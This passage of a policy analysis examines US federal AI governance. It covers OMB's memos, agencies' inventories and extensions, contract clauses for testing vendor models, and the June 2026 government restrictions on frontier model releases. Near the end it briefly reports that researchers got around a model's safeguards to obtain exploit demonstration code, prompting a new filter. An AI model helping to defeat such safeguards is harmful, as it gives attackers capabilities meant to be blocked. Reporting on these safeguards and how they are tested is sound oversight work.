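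The department also deleted one entry without giving a reason. The entry was for AskTSA, a tool that had helped staff sort and summarize customers' questions since December 2024. If the tool is no longer in use, its entry should have stayed for one more year, marked as retired.

One system moved the other way when the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) raised its Answer Engine, a screening tool, to high-impact and reported on its safeguards. Bowman said that this part of the inventory "got more honest", but he objected that TSA had marked the appeal process as not applicable even though the tool could contribute to a traveler being detained or kept off a flight. M-25-21 requires appeals only "when appropriate", which gives TSA some discretion, but a traveler who misses a flight because of a wrong answer would have an obvious reason to appeal.

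None of these entries shows what happened between April 3 and July. If a deployed high-impact system still lacked a safeguard on April 3, the department had to stop using it until the safeguard was in place. ICE kept using at least one such system, Mobile Fortify. Anex-Ries said everyone should have "pretty big questions" about those months. The department did not respond to FedScoop before publication.

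### Extensions in 2024

Agencies had faced a similar deadline under M-24-10, which gave them until December 1, 2024 to put the required safeguards in place for rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI or stop using it. The memo also let them ask for more time. According to OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), an agency had to apply by October 15 and explain why it couldn't comply, how it would limit the risk in the meantime, and how it would eventually put all the safeguards in place. OMB could grant an extension of up to a year and would not renew it.

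As of December 16, 2024, agencies had received extensions for 206 of the 227 uses in the two categories, or 91%, according to the federal Chief Information Officers (CIO) Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. The Council's *AI in Action* describes the same decisions as extensions "in select cases".

VA had 145 of the 227 uses, as FedScoop reported at the time, so at least 124 of the extensions were VA's. OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* lists 351 such uses by January 23, 2025, so the 91% covers only the first release.

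Agencies completed some of the required work for many of the uses that had extensions. According to the CIO Council, they had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the 227 uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. At most 45 uses therefore lacked an assessment and at most 68 lacked an evaluation. Even if those groups didn't overlap, at least 93 of the 206 uses with an extension had both. Agencies may have finished this work between October and December, or needed the extra time for another safeguard, such as reducing newly discovered risks, which was among the practices they most often asked to delay.

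When OMB decided on an extension request, it considered whether a refusal would interrupt critical government services. Many of VA's uses were medical, and a hospital that suddenly switched off a tool its doctors relied on might harm patients. Under any rule that requires agencies to comply or stop using a system, the threat of a shutdown becomes less believable the more an agency depends on the system, and a system that many people depend on can also do a lot of damage when it is wrong. OMB had good reason to grant some of the extensions, but an agency that received them for nearly all its systems also learned that the deadline was flexible.

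In April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 and moved the deadline again, to April 3, 2026. The longest extensions under M-24-10 would have run until December 1, 2025.

M-25-21 has no procedure for extensions, which makes it stricter only for agencies that take it literally. In practice, an agency could miss the 2026 deadline without explaining itself to OMB or offering a plan for limiting the risk, as late agencies had to do in 2024. A short extension with those conditions would probably have protected people better than three months of silence from Homeland Security, provided that OMB was willing to refuse some requests. The CIO Council doesn't report how many requests OMB refused in 2024.

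### No sign of a penalty

Nothing public suggests that OMB has sanctioned any agency for missing the April deadline. FedScoop's reports in April and July mention no penalty, and M-25-21 doesn't set one. The only consequence in the memo is that the agency must stop using the system, which the agency has to enforce itself. OMB may have pressured agencies privately. It has some leverage because it can ask for their documentation at any time and helps set their budgets.

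Other overseers have been more visible. The Small Business Administration's inspector general, for example, disputed how the agency labeled its fraud pilot, but an inspector general can't make an agency turn off a tool.

Since July, two of the ways to avoid the safeguards have become easier. An agency that adopts a tool like ICE's retired résumé screener could cite OPM's August memo on hiring to argue that the safeguards aren't required, as long as an official also reviews each application independently.

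Homeland Security's September directive also makes it easy to set aside the department's own AI rules. Bowman told Wilkinson that the chief AI officer can waive them without notifying the public or Congress, without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, and without an expiration date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center expects that any competent chief AI officer could write a justification explaining away a conflict with government-wide policy.

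## Requirements that depend on vendors and contracts

An agency can switch off a purchased AI system by itself, but it often needs the vendor's help to test the system properly. The vendor usually keeps the code, the training data and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and decides when to release a new version. OMB's memos don't bind vendors, so if a vendor doesn't want to cooperate, the agency can rely only on its rights under the contract.

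Sometimes the vendor doesn't have the information an agency needs, because agencies often buy AI through resellers or as part of a larger software product. OMB acknowledges in M-26-04, its December 2025 memo on large language models, that what an agency can learn in these cases depends on whether the original developer is willing to help. The lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that some AI providers have no contract with the government and may not know that they are supporting a government contract.

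### Testing a model from the outside

The two substitute tests that OMB gives as examples in M-25-21 miss different things.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agency queries the service and observes the outputs | Errors on the kinds of cases the agency tries | Errors on other cases; why the model makes them |
| The agency gives test data to the vendor and receives results | Error rates on a large set of cases | Anything the vendor leaves out of its report; whether it tested the version the agency uses |

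Suppose the benefits agency buys its fraud model as an online service. Before launch, the agency tests the service on 1,000 old claims that it knows are honest. The model flags 20 of them, or 2%, and the agency decides this is acceptable.

Six weeks later the vendor updates the model, which now treats a recent change of address as suspicious. It still flags 2% of most honest claimants, but 30% of those who have just moved. If 3% of honest claimants have just moved, the overall rate of wrong flags is

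0.97 × 2% + 0.03 × 30% ≈ 2.8%

If the agency tests the new version on a fresh sample of 1,000 honest claims, it should expect about 28 flags instead of 20. Two samples can easily differ by that much by chance, so an official could reasonably ignore the increase. But if the agency reruns the original 1,000 claims, it will see about eight new flags, nearly all on people who have just moved. Keeping the old test file is an easy safeguard, but it works only if the agency knows when to use it. With 100,000 honest claimants a year, the update would add about 420 wrong flags in six months.

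If the vendor runs the test, it could report the 2.8% and never mention the people who moved. It could also keep the claims and adjust the model to them, after which a good score would show very little. OMB is more cautious in its purchasing memo, M-25-22, where it tells agencies that the vendor should not have access to the data used in independent evaluations. Agencies may let vendors do the testing "when most appropriate", but must monitor it closely and get results detailed enough for someone else to verify, if practicable. An agency can follow both memos by giving the vendor one set of claims and withholding another.

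### From memo to contract clause

OMB first set out detailed rules for buying AI in *M-24-18* (2024), which directed agencies to align their purchasing policies with M-24-10 and included additional practices for generative AI and biometric systems. M-25-22, which replaced it in April 2025, has no separate requirements for those two kinds of AI, but OMB promised to write "playbooks" about them.

Under M-25-22, contracts for high-impact uses must ensure compliance with the seven minimum practices. Contracts must also let the agency evaluate the system regularly, such as every quarter, and describe how the vendor tests it. These rights are useful, but the terms that would have caught the fraud model's update are weaker. OMB only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before deployment, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one fails. Agencies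 should "consider" requiring notice of new features.

M-25-22 also misstates the definition of high-impact AI, which triggers these terms. A footnote describes it as AI whose output is "the primary basis" for a decision, which is narrower than "a principal basis" in M-25-21. The broader wording should prevail because the footnote refers readers to M-25-21 for the meaning. But a contracting officer who reads only M-25-22 could leave the safeguards out of a contract that needs them.

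M-26-04 focuses on large language models, particularly their political bias. Agencies must decide whether to apply it to other AI models they buy, such as image or voice generators. The memo requires contracts to address the principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Agencies must ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, resources for users, and a way to send feedback. They may ask for test results and training details if they think they need them. OMB advises agencies to make the requirements material to payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor won't fix a violation.

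Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, argues in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) that vendors could supply generic documents because OMB sets no minimum level of detail. This criticism seems right. Hickok also objects that M-26-04 doesn't require independent evaluation, so vendors can evaluate themselves. This is less of a gap than it looks, because OMB wrote the memo to complement M-25-22, whose testing terms still apply.

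An agency can add requirements that OMB left out. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's Acquisition Letter 2026-05 put M-26-04 into a contract clause and went well beyond it. Vendors must give advance written notice of material changes that are likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety, and must check every year that the system still complies. The department also told its buyers to require minimum accuracy thresholds. The program office must complete an impact assessment before it asks for bids, and the CAIO must agree in writing to a high-impact purchase before the contract is awarded.

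Langevin (2026) reports in *Who Governs Government AI?* that agencies and vendors have found it hard to tell at what stage of a purchase the assessment belongs. An early assessment can still shape the contract, but someone has to update it later because it can't describe a model the agency hasn't chosen yet.

The same letter narrows M-26-04. OMB's requirements apply to any large language model an agency buys, but the letter applies only to purchases where AI is "a predominant function". It also excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run national laboratories such as Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. The stricter clause therefore doesn't yet cover some of the places where the department uses the most AI. The department cites the difficulty of applying the policy to research and promises further guidance.

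### Contracts signed before the rules

M-25-22 applies to contracts that agencies put out for bids on or after September 30, 2025, and to older contracts once the agency uses an option to extend them. M-26-04 applies from December 11, 2025. Under that memo, agencies should change existing contracts for language models "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they use an option.

The minimum practices apply to a high-impact system regardless of when the agency signed the contract. An agency that signed a three-year contract in early 2025 had to document by April 2026 that it was testing and monitoring the system. But it might have no right to the vendor's help until 2028. The agency could ask to change the contract sooner, but the vendor could refuse or charge for the change.

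Hickok calls the treatment of existing contracts a "massive loophole", since most of the leading model developers already had contracts. How long it lasts depends on the contract. OpenAI's deal, which cost $1, ran until August 2026. xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to provide its Grok model for $0.42 per agency.

Prices like these also make withholding payment less effective as a remedy, since losing 42 cents doesn't threaten a company the way losing $5 million would. The government would have to threaten to stop using the model, which is harder once thousands of employees depend on it.

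### What GAO found in 13 purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) shows what happens when such terms are missing. The auditors studied 13 AI purchases in depth: four each at the Defense Department and Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at the General Services Administration (GSA). They read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials involved, as well as Commerce Department officials about government-wide work.

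GAO chose the purchases for variety, so they don't represent federal AI contracts in general. All 44 agreements predate M-25-22, the latest being from February 2025, so the review can't show whether the new contract terms work.

The clearest case is a generative AI tool at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) that helped communities write plans for reducing disaster risks. FEMA needed the tool quickly and used an existing contract, which limited the AI terms it could add. Officials told GAO that, as a result, they could not require the vendor to do further testing after the award. They probably knew they were giving up that option, but they would have missed their deadlines with a new contract.

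Officials at all five agencies said that testing was difficult before and after a contract was awarded. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, said that well-defined, universal tests don't exist yet because AI services vary so much. All five agencies also lacked easy access to technical experts. For example, staff buying a system to help decide veterans' benefit claims struggled to write the criteria for choosing a vendor. An agency that can't judge a bid will probably also struggle to judge the vendor's test results later.

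Officials on Maven, a military program that uses AI to find possible targets in images, told GAO that their early contracts lacked the requirements they needed to hold vendors accountable. They added performance metrics to later contracts.

Lessons like this rarely reach other agencies. M-25-22 told GSA to build a shared online repository where agencies could post contract language and other advice, but GAO found that none of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons to put in it. VA retired a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts after deciding it wasn't worth the extra cost. Officials did not write down what they learned, although VA was buying other AI for suicide prevention. FEMA staff found that a damage-assessment model had trouble telling types of dwellings apart. They told the vendor but didn't document the problem.

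OMB wrote that agencies "should" contribute, so this was more a missed opportunity than a broken rule. GAO also looked at policies in force in September 2025, three months before agencies had to update them. All four agencies agreed to start collecting lessons, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. Only executive branch agencies can see the repository, so outsiders can't check whether anyone has added to it.

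### Chatbots that staff can use for anything

A contract for a fraud model has a known purpose, but when an agency buys a general-purpose chatbot, its staff decide what to use it for. One examiner might ask it to shorten an email, while another pastes in a claimant's file and asks whether the claim looks suspicious. The second use could well be high-impact, but the agency bought nothing new and started no project, so nothing prompts anyone to classify it.

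The inventory is little help here. In the collective file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, but as Das and colleagues note, the file describes practices across a whole agency, not individual uses. OMB requires a separate entry for a high-impact use, but that entry helps only if a manager finds out what the examiner is doing.

The agency also can't test a chatbot the way it tests a fraud model, because the results depend on what each person types, and no set of 1,000 prompts covers everything that 10,000 employees will ask. It would be more practical to restrict what staff may use the chatbot for and check a sample of their conversations, which requires logs. The Energy Department's clause makes vendors provide features for logging and auditing conversations, though reading them raises privacy problems.

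Vendors also add AI to products that agencies bought for other purposes. GSA acquired software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor offered a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. M-25-22 excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, although it probably covers a word processor that people use mainly for its AI. M-26-04 is broader because it requires agencies to ask for information about language models inside other software.

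### Buying once for many agencies

Most agencies have little power to change a large vendor's terms, but GSA buys for the whole government. If GSA negotiates a good testing clause, dozens of agencies can use it without each needing its own lawyer and data scientist. Officials in GAO's review said terms already vetted by other agencies would help them.

GSA has started testing the performance of leading models on USAi, its shared platform for chatbots, and comparing the results over time. Its contract language limits vendors' access to users' conversations. Agencies can also share security reviews through a program called FedRAMP, but Hickok points out that these reviews don't detect bias.

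GSA's new contract clause could reach much further. The draft it published in June 2026 would apply to all contracts GSA administers in which a language model processes government data, except for common commercial products and incidental uses. According to Pullin and colleagues, vendors would have to give at least 30 days' notice of a planned material change, which is enough time to rerun an old test file. The government could also run unannounced tests for bias. Pullin and colleagues expected GSA to add the clause to many existing contracts at once through a "mass modification", which would partly solve the problem of older contracts.

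Vendors had a large say in the clause. GSA's first draft, in March, barred AI systems from refusing a request because of the vendor's own policies. GSA removed the provision after industry objected. This was fortunate, because the provision could have overridden USAi's only guardrails. The government had stated that USAi had none "beyond those provided by our model providers", as Hickok reports. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had objections in August, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). GSA issued the final clause around the start of October, with some of the changes that industry wanted and an effective date of October 19, according to Robles's *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (2026).

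There is still little evidence that central buying improves safeguards. GAO concluded that it was too soon to tell which ways of buying AI work best, and the clause has been in effect for less than two months. A shared contract also spreads omissions as readily as safeguards. The existing contract for FEMA's planning tool, which left no room for further testing, came from GSA's own catalog of pre-approved vendors.

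Shared tests have limits too. GSA can check whether a new version of a model has become less reliable in general, a useful test that would be wasteful for 40 agencies to repeat. But it can't find out how often the model would wrongly flag a benefits claimant who has just moved, so the benefits agency still has to test the model on its own claims.

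## What changed when one administration replaced another's memo

Suppose the benefits agency had been notifying every claimant whose payment it stopped after a flag from the fraud model, and then stopped sending the notices. If it stopped in February 2025, it broke a rule, because M-24-10 was still in force and required the notices unless OMB had granted an extension. If it stopped in May 2025, it broke no OMB rule, because M-25-21 had replaced M-24-10 and does not require them. Claimants lose the notice in both cases, but only in February would the agency have failed to carry out a directive. By May, OMB had used its authority to change the directive. Anyone who compares agencies' practices in 2024 and 2026 without checking which requirements were in force will blame agencies for changes that OMB made to the rules.

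### The two texts compared

M-24-10 had 15 minimum practices, nine for all the AI it covered and six more for rights-impacting AI. M-25-21 has seven, partly because OMB merged several practices. Only three of the 15 have no counterpart for systems in ordinary use: plain-language notice to the public, notice to people harmed by a decision, and the chance to opt out.

| Requirement | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Result |
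|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI Officer | Every agency; at least pay grade 15 at smaller agencies; 21 listed duties | Every agency; at least grade 14 at smaller agencies; 10 listed duties | Kept, with softer terms |
| Governance board (24 largest agencies) | Deputy secretary chairs; full board meets at least twice a year | Same chair; no minimum number of meetings | Softened |
| Compliance plan | Public, within 180 days and then every two years | The same | Kept |
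| Inventory | Public and yearly, plus totals for uses left off the list | Public and yearly | Kept; totals dropped |
| Impact assessment | Purpose, risks and data | Also costs, a schedule for reassessment and a signature | Kept; new parts added |
| Testing | Results should show that the AI delivers its benefits with its risks under control; retest at least yearly | Test before deployment and plan for risks; later testing where feasible | Softened |
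| Independent review | Covers the impact assessment and the test results | Covers the impact assessment | Softened |
| Discrimination checks | Compare performance across demographic groups and reduce harmful gaps | Note any data on protected groups; describe plans to reduce unlawful discrimination | Softened; comparison dropped |
| Notice | Tell people when AI leads to a decision against them | Only in pilots, when possible | Dropped |
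| Opting out | A human alternative where practicable, except in areas such as fraud detection | Only in pilots, when possible | Dropped |
| Appeals | For rights-impacting AI, where practicable | For all high-impact AI, when appropriate | Kept |
| Termination | Stop using AI that lacks the safeguards; extensions of up to a year | Stop using it; no extensions | Kept; extensions dropped |
| Generative AI policy | Assess possible uses and set safeguards | Also write a policy within 270 days | Added |

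People affected by a decision lost the most, because OMB no longer requires agencies to tell them that AI was involved. They can still appeal, and OMB extended appeals beyond the rights-impacting AI that M-24-10 had covered. But a claimant who doesn't know that a model flagged the claim has no reason to ask whether the model was wrong. Other laws fill part of the gap. OMB noted in its response to public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), that due process and other legal rules on notice apply whatever the memo requires. An agency may therefore still have to tell a claimant that it has stopped a payment, even if the notice doesn't mention AI.

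The end of opting out matters less for the fraud model, because M-24-10 never required an opt-out from AI used solely to detect fraud.

M-25-21 also dropped the requirement that agencies weigh an AI system's benefits against its risks, a less visible cut that may have larger effects. In M-24-10, OMB told agencies not to use a system if its benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" its risks, or if tests failed to show that it worked and that its risks were under control. M-25-21 requires them to stop if they can't properly reduce the risks. An official who found that the fraud model caught very little fraud and wrongly flagged hundreds of people could have cited M-24-10 to reject it, but under M-25-21 has to argue from a general duty to manage risk.

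OMB also stopped requiring agencies to report yearly totals for AI uses they don't list individually. The totals had to show how many of those uses affected rights or safety and whether they complied. Outsiders would have had at least these totals for the Defense Department, which publishes no inventory.

Some of the additions are improvements. One named official must now sign for the risk of each high-impact system. In 2024 OMB had rejected a request to name the people responsible for each part of a compliance plan, arguing that a static list would cause confusion as staff changed. Signing each system's file avoids that problem, though the public doesn't see the signature.

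OMB kept the rule on waivers almost unchanged, and the sentence that lets a chief AI officer grant one is identical in both memos. The earlier memo, M-24-10, already required a public summary of each waiver, although Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) presents public disclosure of waivers as new.

Where the new text is looser, agencies have to work out more of the details themselves. The Federation of American Scientists warned that this could produce "fragmented governance", with uneven protection for the people most affected. A department with its own testing staff may carry on much as before, but a small agency that relied on OMB's more detailed instructions may not know how to replace them.

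### Why so much survived

Brookings found the continuity between the memos more striking than the change. Congress may have required the parts that survived, or both administrations may have wanted them. If statutes explain most of the continuity, most of the surviving parts should be ones Congress required.

| | Kept, at least in part | Cut back sharply or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| **Congress required it** | The memo itself, compliance plans, inventories | Guidance on discrimination |
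| **Congress did not require it** | Chief AI Officers, governance boards, testing, independent review, appeals, termination | Notice, opting out, totals for unlisted uses |

The top left cell fits the statutory explanation. In its purchasing memo, OMB described M-25-21 as an update of the guidance that the AI in Government Act requires, so it evidently considered issuing M-25-21 a legal duty. The paragraph on compliance plans cites the same act and is nearly the same in M-25-21 and the memo it replaced.

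But most of the provisions that survived are in the row below, and the two acts, in Title 40 of the U.S. Code, don't require them. The acts' closest provision to a CAIO requirement is that OMB's memo identify the responsibilities of the officials who manage AI. OMB could have met that by giving the work to agencies' existing technology chiefs.

The statutes also did little to preserve detailed guidance on bias, a subject Congress had named. The AI in Government Act tells OMB to identify best practices for "identifying, assessing, and mitigating any discriminatory impact or bias". M-24-10 set out a procedure for this, from looking for data that could stand in for race or age to stopping use of the AI if the agency couldn't fix the problem. M-25-21 cites the act when it mentions unlawful discrimination and asks agencies to describe their plans for reducing it, but gives no procedure for finding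 it. The act makes it hard for OMB to leave the subject out, but OMB could argue that M-25-21 says enough, since Congress didn't say how detailed the best practices had to be.

Agreement between the administrations explains more of the pattern, and evidence for it predates 2025. In 2020, President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which directed agencies to use AI that was accurate, reliable and effective. M-25-21 cites that order repeatedly. The cuts partly fit this explanation too, because OMB removed the references to equity and underserved communities, on which the two administrations openly disagreed.

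Agreement explains less well why the notice and opt-out requirements disappeared, since neither is an obviously partisan idea. But both create work for agencies, and M-25-21 calls for "the minimum number of requirements necessary" for trustworthy use. Editing a memo is also easier than writing one. Executive Order 14179 directed OMB to revise M-24-10, and the identical sentence on waivers suggests that someone worked from the old text. Some requirements may have survived because nobody objected to them strongly enough to remove them.

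The acts may have helped indirectly. Congress requires a memo, so OMB had to have some text in force, and the old memo was available to work from. Without that requirement, the new administration could have withdrawn M-24-10 without replacing it, though whether it would have done so is unknown.

A commenter on OMB's 2023 draft doubted that OMB had the power to impose the rule that agencies must stop using non-compliant AI. OMB replied by citing three sources of authority: the AI in Government Act, its older powers over government information technology, and a clause in the Advancing American AI Act about "any other issue or concern" relevant to appropriate use. These may allow OMB to impose the rule, but none of them obliges it to. The third expires on December 23, 2027.

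OMB's duty to update the memo also ends, in 2036 or 2037 depending on whether one follows OMB's reading or GAO's. The section that created an AI Center of Excellence at the General Services Administration expired in December 2025. The statutory duty to require inventories ends in February 2028. That expiration could show whether an administration will keep a requirement that Congress no longer imposes, but the evidence would be imperfect because OMB's inventory instructions also rest on Executive Order 13960, which would still apply unless a President revoked it.

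### The ten weeks after the revocation

No statute kept Executive Order 14110 in force. President Trump revoked it and other Biden-era orders on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148. The revocation ended tasks that existed only in the order. None of the current requirements that GAO listed that July has the order as a source.

Brookings notes that the revocation did not address actions agencies had already taken under the order. Their policies stayed in place until somebody withdrew them, and agencies still needed a Chief AI Officer because M-24-10 also required one. Three days after the revocation, Executive Order 14179 started a review of what remained from the previous administration and directed OMB to revise the memo.

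M-24-10 remained in force because it also relied on the two acts. But it referred to an interagency council and a task force on hiring AI specialists, and both had drawn their authority from the revoked order. OMB may have continued to convene the council informally. M-25-21 later gave the council a new basis and required OMB to convene it by early July 2025.

For about ten weeks, agencies had to follow a memo that the President had told OMB to rewrite. The deadline for its safeguards, December 1, 2024, had already passed, so agencies had to stop using any rights-impacting system that lacked them unless it had an extension or a waiver. A manager who had not yet started an impact assessment in February could reasonably expect the requirements to change by spring. The assessment was still legally required, but the work might have been wasted.

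Agencies that waited to write their AI strategies could avoid unnecessary work. M-24-10 required the largest agencies to publish their strategies by March 28, 2025, six days before OMB replaced the memo. M-25-21 gave them about six more months and changed what the strategies had to include. An agency that had met the March deadline would have written a section on its equity goals that OMB no longer asked for. FedScoop described the strategies due that fall as the first that agencies had to submit.

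There is little public evidence of whether agencies suspended work on the safeguards themselves, and an annual inventory can't show a ten-week pause. Some agencies probably suspended it, and others may have continued because their own policies required it or their staff thought the work was worthwhile.

OMB's new deadline for the safeguards fell 16 months after the old one, even for systems that should already have met the earlier rules. The extension covered every practice, so it helped the agencies that were furthest behind the most. Some delay was reasonable, because a new administration needs time to rewrite policy and agencies need time to adjust, but OMB could have kept the old deadline for practices it hardly changed, such as operator training.

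### Faster adoption and safeguards in the same memo

M-25-21 tells agencies to "lean forward" on adopting AI and to remove bureaucratic requirements that slow it down. It also tells them to protect civil rights and privacy, and to stop high-impact uses that lack the required safeguards.

M-24-10 had combined the same two goals. In 2024, OMB called AI innovation a core objective and turned down a request that agencies wait to remove barriers until they had finished the preliminary tasks in Executive Order 14110. The conflict between the two goals existed before OMB shifted the emphasis toward speed in 2025.

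The memo's text gives safeguards priority for high-impact AI, because an agency must stop using a non-compliant system but faces no such consequence for adopting AI slowly. The daily incentives, however, favor adoption. The same CAIO has to promote AI and oversee its risks, often with the same few staff, and a new tool is easier to show to the agency's head than a problem that testing prevented. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), agencies would also assess the maturity of their AI adoption to track progress.

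The fact sheet sensibly reconciles the two goals by applying them mainly to different systems. CAIOs are to promote adoption of lower-risk AI and reduce the risks of higher-impact AI. A tool that tidies meeting notes can launch quickly, while the fraud model waits for its test. This works if agencies label their systems correctly, but it also gives an office in a hurry a reason to prefer the lower-risk label. The Office of Personnel Management's hiring memo, which FedScoop described as an attempt to clear the path for more AI, relies on the distinction between lower-risk and higher-impact systems.

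*OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who saw a "clear tension" between the memos' goals and reports of how the government was using AI. One report alleged that the Department of Government Efficiency had used AI to help decide whether federal employees should keep their jobs. Both memos list termination of employment among the uses that OMB presumes need safeguards. If the reports were accurate, the officials involved needed either those safeguards or a documented reason why they didn't apply.

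#### What agencies wrote about

The agencies' own plans don't clearly show which goal took priority. FedScoop read roughly 20 compliance plans and 14 strategies from 2025 but did not count the pages or money devoted to each goal. The strategies covered training, examples of AI uses and governance systems.

OMB determined much of what agencies' strategies would cover. M-24-10 had listed nine topics for a strategy, three of them about governance, risk or equity. M-25-21 calls for the agency's most important AI uses and for plans in seven areas, only one of which is managing risk. An agency that devotes most of its strategy to infrastructure and staff may just be following OMB's instructions.

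The compliance plans had more on safeguards. Homeland Security had written the risk management framework it promised a year earlier, the Labor Department described a form for assessing impacts, and the Energy Department had set up a working group with a checklist for identifying high-impact AI. All but three of the plans explained how the agency would handle waivers, but none reported granting one. The plans contain much less about what happened when agencies applied these procedures.

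#### Did the earlier rules delay useful tools?

The government said it rewrote the memos because agencies were adopting AI too slowly and people were losing out as a result. In the White House announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer described a "widening gap" in adoption and blamed it largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes."

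Delay can do harm. If a tool finds cancers that radiologists miss, patients could die because of a six-month wait for a signature. Merging the two old risk categories should also save some work, because an agency now makes one decision about each system instead of two.

The evidence that M-24-10's safeguards caused much of the gap is weak, though. The safeguards became mandatory only in December 2024, four months before OMB replaced them, and nearly all the systems in the first count had extensions. Agencies may have held back earlier because they expected the rules. Adoption might have been faster without the memo, but reported AI uses still nearly doubled in 2024 at the agencies that GAO followed.

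The agencies' own complaints point mostly to other causes. FedScoop found that agencies reported much the same barriers in 2025 as in 2024, although OMB had rewritten the safeguards in between. Six months may have been too short for the new memo to make a difference. The Transportation Department gave some support to the government's argument by listing security and compliance processes among the things that "create friction".

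In both years the Energy Department complained that staff couldn't get the latest AI tools because the services were waiting for a FedRAMP security review. That review is separate from the AI safeguards, so weaker testing rules would not have shortened the wait. In 2024 OMB had refused to use the security review to check the safeguards, because it doesn't show whether a text summarizer that is safe for news articles is also safe for veterans' benefit applications.

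## When implementation goes further than the text: government testing of new AI models

The Trump administration cut back OMB's safeguards for agencies' own AI in April 2025. In the summer of 2026, it was deciding when private companies could release new AI models, weeks after the President had signed an order that describes government review as voluntary. The order directs several agencies to build a testing program, but its effects fall on AI companies. In this case, the government seems to have done more than the order called for.

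### What the order says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. The order gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified process for measuring AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", roughly how well a model can break into computer systems, and to design a "voluntary framework" with AI developers. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

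Under the framework, a company can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. Under the order, the 30 days end when the company releases the model to its trusted partners, so the public could wait longer, although summaries such as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describe this as access before public release. The order doesn't specify what happens if the government finds a problem, but it states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

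The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already had voluntary agreements with major developers to test their models for national security risks before release. The order doesn't mention CAISI, although Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, noted that the new assessments could build on the center's evaluations.

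Some early critics thought the order was too weak. On June 5, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order provided the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. A week later, the government forced a company to withdraw two models.

### From June 9 to July 9

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense.

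On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, without a license, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction applied "until further notice". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

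The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI's tests give little support to the original restriction, though Commerce may have had other evidence.

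Lutnick let approved organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable returned to the public on July 1. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick said Commerce could reimpose the restrictions.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on June 26. It released the model to the public on July 9, after what Axios' *Scoop* (2026)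 called a "green light" from the administration. In the meantime, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, and the company had made many changes as a result, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

| | The order of June 2 | What happened in June and July |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency lead; Commerce is consulted | Commerce restricted Anthropic; two White House offices approached OpenAI |
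| The company's choice | Free to stay out | Anthropic faced penalties; OpenAI agreed to a request |
| Length | Up to 30 days of access before release to partners | Controls on Anthropic's models for 18 days, with no end date when they began; 13 days of limited release for GPT-5.6 |
| Public release | No government role | Companies waited for approval |

The periods were shorter than the order's 30 days. What grew was the government's say over the result.

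### Is it licensing?

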